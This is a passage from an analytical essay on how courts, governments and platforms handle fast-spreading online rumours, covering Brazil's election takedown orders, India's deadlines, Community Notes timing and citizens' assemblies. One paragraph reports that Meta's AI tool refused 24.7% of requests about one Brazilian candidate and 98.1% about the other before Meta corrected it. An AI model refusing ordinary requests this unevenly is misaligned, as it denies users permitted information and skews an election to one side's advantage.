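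Nepal comes closest to having a long delay, because governments failed for years to act on a demand that most of the public shared. But pressure built up during those years and then broke through at once, much as Jones and Baumgartner describe for policies that friction holds in place, rather than opinion swinging back and forth. If voters turned against Shah because his reforms were slow to show results, and the next government reversed them just as they began to work, Nepal would start to look like Gros's model, though this would take several elections.

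## Faster government, slower spread, or neither

Most proposals for dealing with fast opinion resemble the ways to steady a shower that keeps swinging between hot and cold: shorten the pipe, turn the tap more gently, or wait for several temperature readings before touching it. Emergency powers let the state respond sooner, sharing limits and feed controls make cascades slower or smaller, and citizens' assemblies gather opinion for months before a parliament acts on it. Some people would leave the gap between fast opinion and slow government as it is.

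The most direct way to shorten the delay in Gros's model would be to hold elections more often. The Chartists, who campaigned for working men's votes in Britain from 1838, wanted annual parliamentary elections, the only one of their six demands that Britain has never met. Replacing four-year terms with annual elections would cut the average wait for a vote from two years to six months. But laws would still take as long to write and carry out, and a passing mood would be more likely to coincide with an election. When governments talk about keeping up with social media, they usually mean responding faster to particular posts, which does not turn voters' wishes into policy any sooner.

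### Removal within hours

A 2022 resolution by Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) gave platforms two hours to obey an order to remove false claims about the voting or the count, or one hour from two days before an election until three days after it. Platforms that missed the deadline faced a fine of 100,000 to 150,000 reais for each further hour. Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* quotes the electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser as saying that ordinary courts might take a month to remove what the electoral court can take down in an hour or two.

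Even these deadlines are long compared with the life of a tweet. If a tweet has a half-life of 80 minutes and its views decay exponentially, it has had about 65% of them after two hours and 79% after three. The countdown also starts only when the platform receives the order, when the post may already be hours old. Removal works better for news videos, which draw views for longer.

Brazil's 2026 election tested the system heavily. By 1 October, the electoral courts had received 9,571 cases about disinformation and digital propaganda, up from about 3,400 in the same period of 2022 (Spagnuolo, *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, 2026).

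One case concerned posts linking Flávio Bolsonaro, a right-wing presidential candidate, to a supposed scheme to stop recognising Our Lady of Aparecida as Brazil's patron saint. A single judge ordered the posts' removal on 25 September. The full court upheld the order on 30 September but narrowed it, according to *Brazil's electoral court trims the gag order on patron saint posts* (Ribeiro, 2026). The first round was on 4 October, so the broader order was in force for five of the last nine days before the vote.

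Other orders took effect before the full court had reviewed them. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE manda retirar do ar publicações de Lula, Janja e deputados* (2026) describes one to remove posts in which President Lula, his wife and several deputies criticised Bolsonaro. The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Upholds Flávio Post Ban 20 Oct* (2026) reports that on 20 October, five days before the runoff, the full court unanimously upheld the removal of posts tying Bolsonaro to a police investigation. These reviews are a safeguard, but if the court restores a post after polling day, voters who had not seen it can no longer read it before voting.

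Two days before the runoff, a judge on the court also told Meta and X not to recommend election posts by two pro-Bolsonaro influencers to people who didn't follow them, and to report on the posts' reach every six hours. This was milder than removal, because followers could still read the posts. But the judge imposed it even though he accepted that the evidence did not prove the algorithms had favoured the influencers, as Grandi reported in *TSE exige relatórios da Meta e do X sobre Nikolas e Marçal* (2026).

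Speed also limits what a court can find out. In a case brought by a coalition opposed to Bolsonaro, the court gave Meta 17 urgent orders about the distribution of posts, advertising and AI-generated content. In his vote in the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, written after the runoff, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze found that Meta had obeyed many of them late or only in part, and proposed a fine of 7.5 million reais (about $1.5 million). According to Meta's own data, its AI tool had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% about the other before Meta corrected it. But the fast procedure does not allow expert evidence, and Bellizze could not establish whether Meta had meant to favour anyone.

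Tight deadlines can also make companies remove too much. Rechmann and Ramalho (2026), in *Portaria do TSE pode incentivar remoção preventiva de conteúdos*, report concern that a new court rule will encourage platforms to remove posts pre-emptively to look efficient. France's Constitutional Council struck down similar deadlines in 2020. It reasoned that a company given 24 hours to judge a complaint, or one hour for some kinds of post, would remove lawful posts to avoid a heavy fine for getting it wrong.

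India's rules give the executive more power than Brazil's, because government officials as well as courts can demand removal, whereas in Brazil judges give the orders. In February 2026, India cut the deadline for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three, and to two hours for intimate images shared without consent, according to Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment*. Hairsine (2026), in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*, says the three-hour limit applies to requests from the authorities. The same amendments require platforms to label AI-generated material and do more to detect unlawful content themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

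Policy Circle warns that the three-hour deadline could lead to opaque censorship and keep small companies out of the market, since a platform with four moderators would struggle to have one on duty at all hours. The deadline also leaves little time to judge whether a post is unlawful or merely embarrasses the ministry that complained. X had already challenged the online system through which Indian officials send such orders, but the Karnataka High Court dismissed the challenge in September 2025.

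### Europe's crisis powers and Taiwan's rebuttals

The EU's Digital Services Act contains a crisis mechanism, which negotiators added after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It works in four steps.

1. A serious threat to public security or public health arises in the EU or a significant part of it.
2. A board of national regulators recommends that the European Commission act.
3. The Commission requires one or more of the largest platforms to assess whether their services are making the threat worse, and to take proportionate measures if so.
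4. The platforms choose the measures and report back. The requirement lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

During the negotiations, digital rights groups objected to letting an executive body both declare an emergency and supervise the response. The board's role and the time limit partly address this objection, and a platform that chooses its own measures has more freedom than one under a removal order. But the mechanism covers only some of the cases that worry people. A candidate's undeclared TikTok advertising, for example, does not obviously threaten public security. The Commission relied on its ordinary powers after the Hamas attack in October 2023 and after Romania annulled its election in December 2024.

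Taiwan's government has tried to answer rumours quickly instead of removing them. Audrey Tang, then the minister responsible for digital policy, described a "2-2-2" rule of thumb, under which a ministry should respond within 20 minutes, in no more than 200 words and with two pictures. Tang also wanted the answers to be funny so that people would share them.

The best-known example comes from February 2020, when a rumour spread that the production of face masks would use up the material for toilet paper. Shoppers emptied the shelves. The premier, Su Tseng-chang, published a cartoon of his own backside, captioned with a reminder that everybody has only one. In it he explained that toilet paper was made from South American pulp and masks from materials made in Taiwan. According to Tang, the panic buying died down within a day or two. The cartoon probably helped, but panic buying also tends to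 stop when people run out of room to store more.

A mistaken rebuttal does less damage than a mistaken removal, because people can still read the original and decide for themselves. But a government can use a quick, amusing rebuttal to dismiss a true story, and people who distrust the government may not believe even a correct one. Officials must also be free to publish the facts. After the Southport attack, English police said the rumoured name was false, but the law stopped them from giving the real one. Taiwan has used jokes to rebut rumours, but its police have also used a public-order law to pursue people for spreading them, and courts have thrown out many of the cases.

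### Limits, prompts and pauses

WhatsApp cannot read its users' encrypted messages, so it has tried to slow all forwarding instead of judging what people forward. In 2018, after rumours on the app had led mobs in India to kill people, it let Indian users forward a message to no more than five chats at once. It extended the limit worldwide in January 2019 and said that forwarding had fallen by 25%. In April 2020, it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded through a chain of five or more forwards. WhatsApp reported that the number of such messages then fell by 70%.

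*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), by Philipe Melo and colleagues, used data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia to simulate WhatsApp's five-chat forwarding limit. It found that such limits could greatly delay a message but could not stop a very contagious one from eventually spreading through the network. A delay may hold a message back until after polling day or give officials time to reply. But the limits also slow flood warnings and genuine news of a massacre.

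In 2020, Twitter introduced two prompts to make people think before sharing. The first asked users who were about to retweet an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first. Twitter said people who saw this prompt opened articles 40% more often. The second, added shortly before that year's American election, showed everyone who tried to retweet a box for adding a comment. Retweets fell by 23% and retweets with comments rose by 26%, so sharing fell by 20% overall. The additional comments added little to public debate, as 45% of them were a single word. Twitter removed the box in December.

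That result is unusually relevant to cascades because Twitter changed the button for everybody, not just for scattered participants in an experiment. But there was no comparison group, and the weeks around a presidential election are not typical.

TikTok tested a warning on videos that fact-checkers could not verify, and reported that viewers shared them 24% less. A gentler prompt asks people to think about whether a headline is accurate. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2022) combined 20 experiments with 26,863 participants and found that such prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10%.

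That could shrink a cascade by much more than 10%. If each share of a false story led to 0.85 further shares on average, cutting that figure by 10% would lower the expected total from nearly 7 shares to just over 4. It is less clear whether the prompts achieve this on a real platform, because the experiments measured what people said they would share, and people soon start clicking away a prompt they see every day.

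Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall steeply. Some researchers and campaigners have proposed that platforms do something similar, and stop recommending any post that is being shared fast enough until somebody has checked it. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022), by Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, fitted a model of contagion to 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading claims during the 2020 election. It concluded that common remedies would achieve little on their own but could do a lot in combination.

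Facebook tried a manual version of the pause in October 2020. Three weeks before the election, the New York Post published a story based on emails from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Facebook reduced the story's distribution while it waited for fact-checkers, and Twitter blocked links to it for about two days. Other newspapers later authenticated many of the emails, and in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that Facebook should not have demoted the story. A story paused for a few days can lose much of its audience, and close to an election the pause may have the same effect as removing the story.

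Brazil set its pause in advance and limited it to one kind of content. The electoral court banned AI-altered images and voices of candidates from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, as Richter reported in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (2026). The rule applies to every candidate, so nobody has to decide at the last minute which story is suspicious. But it does not affect fakes that circulate earlier, and somebody still has to find and remove the ones that break it.

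### The right to leave a ranked feed

Since August 2023, the Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms in the EU to offer at least one version of their recommendations that is not based on profiling the user. The law doesn't require this version to be chronological, so a company could fill it with the most popular posts. Companies can also make it tiresome to use. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to the profiled feed each time they reopened the app, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom sued.

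Australia has now put a similar choice into law. The September version of its bill required platforms to show users a pop-up offering to switch the algorithm off (Pearlman, 2026, *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*). Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act about 11 weeks later, on 25 November. Users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). They can also choose to have posts from accounts they follow appear first every time they log in (GeekRadar, 2026, *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands*). Companies have 12 months to prepare.

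Most of the experts whose views Pearlman reported would have preferred the opposite default, with no algorithm unless the user asks for one. The default matters because most people leave settings alone. Only 24% of participants in the 2023 experiment on X had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

The effect on cascades depends on how many people switch. If ranking had raised the average number of further shares each share prompts from 0.8 to 0.9, and 24% of users then left the ranked feed, the average would fall to 0.876 and the expected total number of shares would fall from 10 to about 8. A default that moved almost everyone off the ranked feed would bring the total close to 5. In either case, people would keep following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to.

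Letting users choose their feed removes no posts, so it is one of the least intrusive proposals. The rest of the Australian Act is more controversial, because it requires companies to prevent foreseeable harm and lets courts fine them up to 5% of their global revenue. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The American ambassador warned that vague definitions of harm would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

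### Fifteen hours to a correction

Community Notes on X let users correct posts, so nobody in government decides what is true. A contributor proposes a note, others rate it, and X shows it to everyone if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The algorithm estimates each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n,

where μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term is large when the rater's outlook, f_u, matches the note's slant, f_n. A note that delights only one side therefore gets a high f_n and a low i_n. X shows notes whose i_n is high enough, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) uses the same quantity as its measure of helpfulness. If all the early ratings come from people with similar views, the algorithm cannot tell whether the note is helpful or just partisan, so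 it has to wait for others.

That wait is long compared with the life of a post. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that the first helpful note appeared a median of 15.3 hours after the post, which is more than 11 half-lives of a typical tweet. The mean was 65.7 hours, because some notes took days. Posts that attract notes tend to be popular and keep drawing readers for longer than a typical tweet, so a late note can still reach some of them. But *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened.

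Studies of health notes have measured the delay at each stage. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), the median wait was 10.4 hours for someone to write a note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict on it. *Better with Experience* (2026) put both stages at roughly six to seven hours, depending on whether the post contained text, pictures or video. The two studies sampled different notes, so the lower figures don't show that the system got faster.

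The later a note appears, the fewer reposts it prevents. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* found that reposts fall by 46% once a note is attached. If 80% of the reposts have already happened, the note prevents 46% of the remaining 20%, or about 9% of the total. A note that appeared after half the reposts would prevent 23%, and one that appeared after a fifth would prevent 37%.

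Most misleading posts on X never get a Community Note. According to *Needs More Ratings*, X never shows a note on 91% of the posts where someone has proposed one. If notes prevent 9% of reposts on the rest, and all the posts are equally popular, they prevent less than 1% of reposts across the whole group.

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, although human contributors still decide which ones it shows. The AI programs helped raise the number of notes rated helpful each day by 86% over the following year, as Miller, Baxter and colleagues reported in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). The largest of these programs, which X's Community Notes team built, wrote 52% of helpful notes in June 2026. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written ones, so many of these posts might otherwise have had none.

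AI has probably also shortened the wait for a first draft. On posts where other writers also proposed notes, X's AI program proposed the first one 60% of the time. It checks some new posts again after 45 minutes and can revise an unsuccessful note an hour later. But Miller and colleagues cite an academic AI program that was slower than human contributors.

Even if notes are written faster, they still have to wait for ratings. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will show it, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, notes were rated helpful a median of 6.2 hours after they were written, so even a note written the moment a post appeared would typically arrive after more than four half-lives. The figures on AI writers show more notes and earlier drafts, but they do not show that readers see corrections while a post is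 still spreading fastest. *Needs More Ratings* tries to improve how the system selects notes instead of producing more of them, which seems a better way to reduce the remaining delay. However, a system that decides on less evidence could also show more bad notes.

### Gathering opinion before acting on it

A government could also respond to average opinion over a year instead of opinion on the day when complaints peak. If a scandal shifts the polls by 5 points for one month and they then recover, the average of 12 monthly polls moves by only 0.4 points.

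Smoothing adds delay, because an average includes old opinions. In the simple shower equation, a government that responds to opinion four years late keeps the loop stable as long as its reaction is weaker than 0.39 per year. If it responds to a one-year average instead, still four years late, the limit falls to 0.35, and with a two-year average it falls to 0.32. A reaction of one-third per year would therefore be stable with the one-year average but unstable with the two-year one. Smoothing works best when governments can act promptly once they have gathered people's views.

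Citizens' assemblies try to improve opinion as well as average it. Organisers choose people by lot, adjust the selection to make the group resemble the population, and pay for experts and several weekends of discussion. Ireland's assembly had 99 members and a judge as chair, and it discussed abortion over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. Of the members who voted, 64% wanted abortion available in early pregnancy without restriction as to reason. In a referendum in May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly's vote was a good guide to the referendum result, and the process gave politicians time to consider a subject they had avoided for years.

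After protests against a fuel tax, French President Macron set up a climate convention of 150 citizens, which produced 149 proposals in June 2020. He had promised to pass them on "without a filter", but the government then weakened or dropped many of them. When the members met again to judge the government's treatment of their proposals, they gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Even when an assembly can produce a steady, considered demand, the government may respond late or not at all.

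Assemblies have other weaknesses. Whoever chooses the question and the experts can influence the answer, and people who give up several weekends for politics may differ from those who decline. The deliberation also reaches few people directly, so the rest of the country may still be arguing over the latest rumour. To make consultation regular, Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. The council chooses topics for temporary assemblies, and the regional parliament has to respond to their recommendations.

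A waiting period is a simpler way to smooth opinion, because a measure passes only if it still has support later. For example, suppose a proposal is usually unpopular but has a majority one week in ten. A single vote at a random time would pass it 10% of the time. Requiring a second vote, far enough from the first to be independent, would reduce that to 1%. But it would also reduce the chance of passing a usually popular proposal that loses its majority one week in ten, from 90% to 81%. Waiting periods favour the status quo, so they suit constitutional changes better than urgent measures.

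### Leaving the gap alone

The case for doing nothing is that slow institutions already average out brief swings in opinion, so a parliament loses nothing by ignoring a rumour that people soon forget. Doing nothing also avoids the risks that a hurried judge might order a lawful post removed, or that a minister might gain an emergency power that a successor could abuse.

This argument works well for policy, where a parliament can usually take up next year what it ignored this year, but poorly for harm that is over before an institution responds. Madison's senate would not have helped in Southport, where rioters had burned cars and injured police officers within a day and a half of the attack. It would not have helped in Romania either, where the court could annul a vote but could not recreate the election that voters would have had without hidden advertising.

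However, a government can respond to a riot without passing a new law. England's police and criminal courts could already act within days, so its legislature could stay slow. Similarly, an electoral authority can publish rules on advertising and AI before a campaign, then enforce them quickly. The risk is greatest when an institution makes up a rule and applies it in the same week, as Romania's court did.

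A fast decision is also less dangerous if it expires, or if somebody else must soon confirm it. The EU's crisis measures lapse after a few months, and Brazil's full electoral court reviews urgent orders by single judges. These safeguards work better for policy than for elections, because a mistake that lasts five days can cover most of the final week of a campaign.

### When the government is the danger

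The case for faster state powers depends on the state using them well. In *Militant Platform Democracy* (2026), Daniel Kreiss and Lorcan Neill of the University of North Carolina consider what platforms should do when the state won't. They explained the paper in an interview, *Why Social Media Platforms Should Adopt a 'Militant Democracy' Framework* (Hendrix, 2026).

The idea of militant democracy comes from the 1930s, when the political scientist Karl Loewenstein watched fascists use free speech, free assembly and elections to win power and then abolish all three. He argued that a democracy could restrict such people's rights before they took office. In practice, this has usually meant state action, such as banning a party or its symbols.

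Kreiss and Neill adapt the idea to countries where the state has become the threat. Kreiss thinks regulating platforms is a good idea in normal times. But if an anti-democratic leader controls the regulator, he argues, more regulation is like "giving the car keys to the drunk". Neill says rules from such a government would probably make things worse and increase the autocrat's power. They therefore want more attention to platforms' own content policies, which they think should be based on democratic principles.

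Recent cases support the warning that governments could misuse fast removal powers. Nepal's government used a registration rule to block 26 platforms, and Orbán's government in Hungary filled the media council with its own nominees. A power to order content removed within three hours could help stop a rumour, but it could also let such a government silence an opposition candidate in the last days of a campaign, before any court heard an appeal.

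But platforms are not obviously safer guardians. Their owners are unelected and may share an autocrat's interests or depend on his goodwill, a problem Hendrix raises in introducing the interview. Platforms also make serious mistakes without government pressure. *Social Media When Elections Are Close* (McSherry, 2026) describes how Meta suspended a major political Instagram account for hours on 17 October 2026, during a big push for early voting in the United States. Meta denied deliberate interference and blamed a mistake.

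A platform also has to judge correctly which governments threaten democracy. In 2024, X refused orders from Brazil's Supreme Court to block several accounts, and Elon Musk called the judge responsible a dictator. The judge had been investigating attempts to overturn the 2022 election. The court blocked X in Brazil for more than five weeks, until the company complied and paid its fines. Musk's supporters thought he was resisting an authoritarian judge, while many Brazilians thought the judge was defending their democracy against people like Musk.
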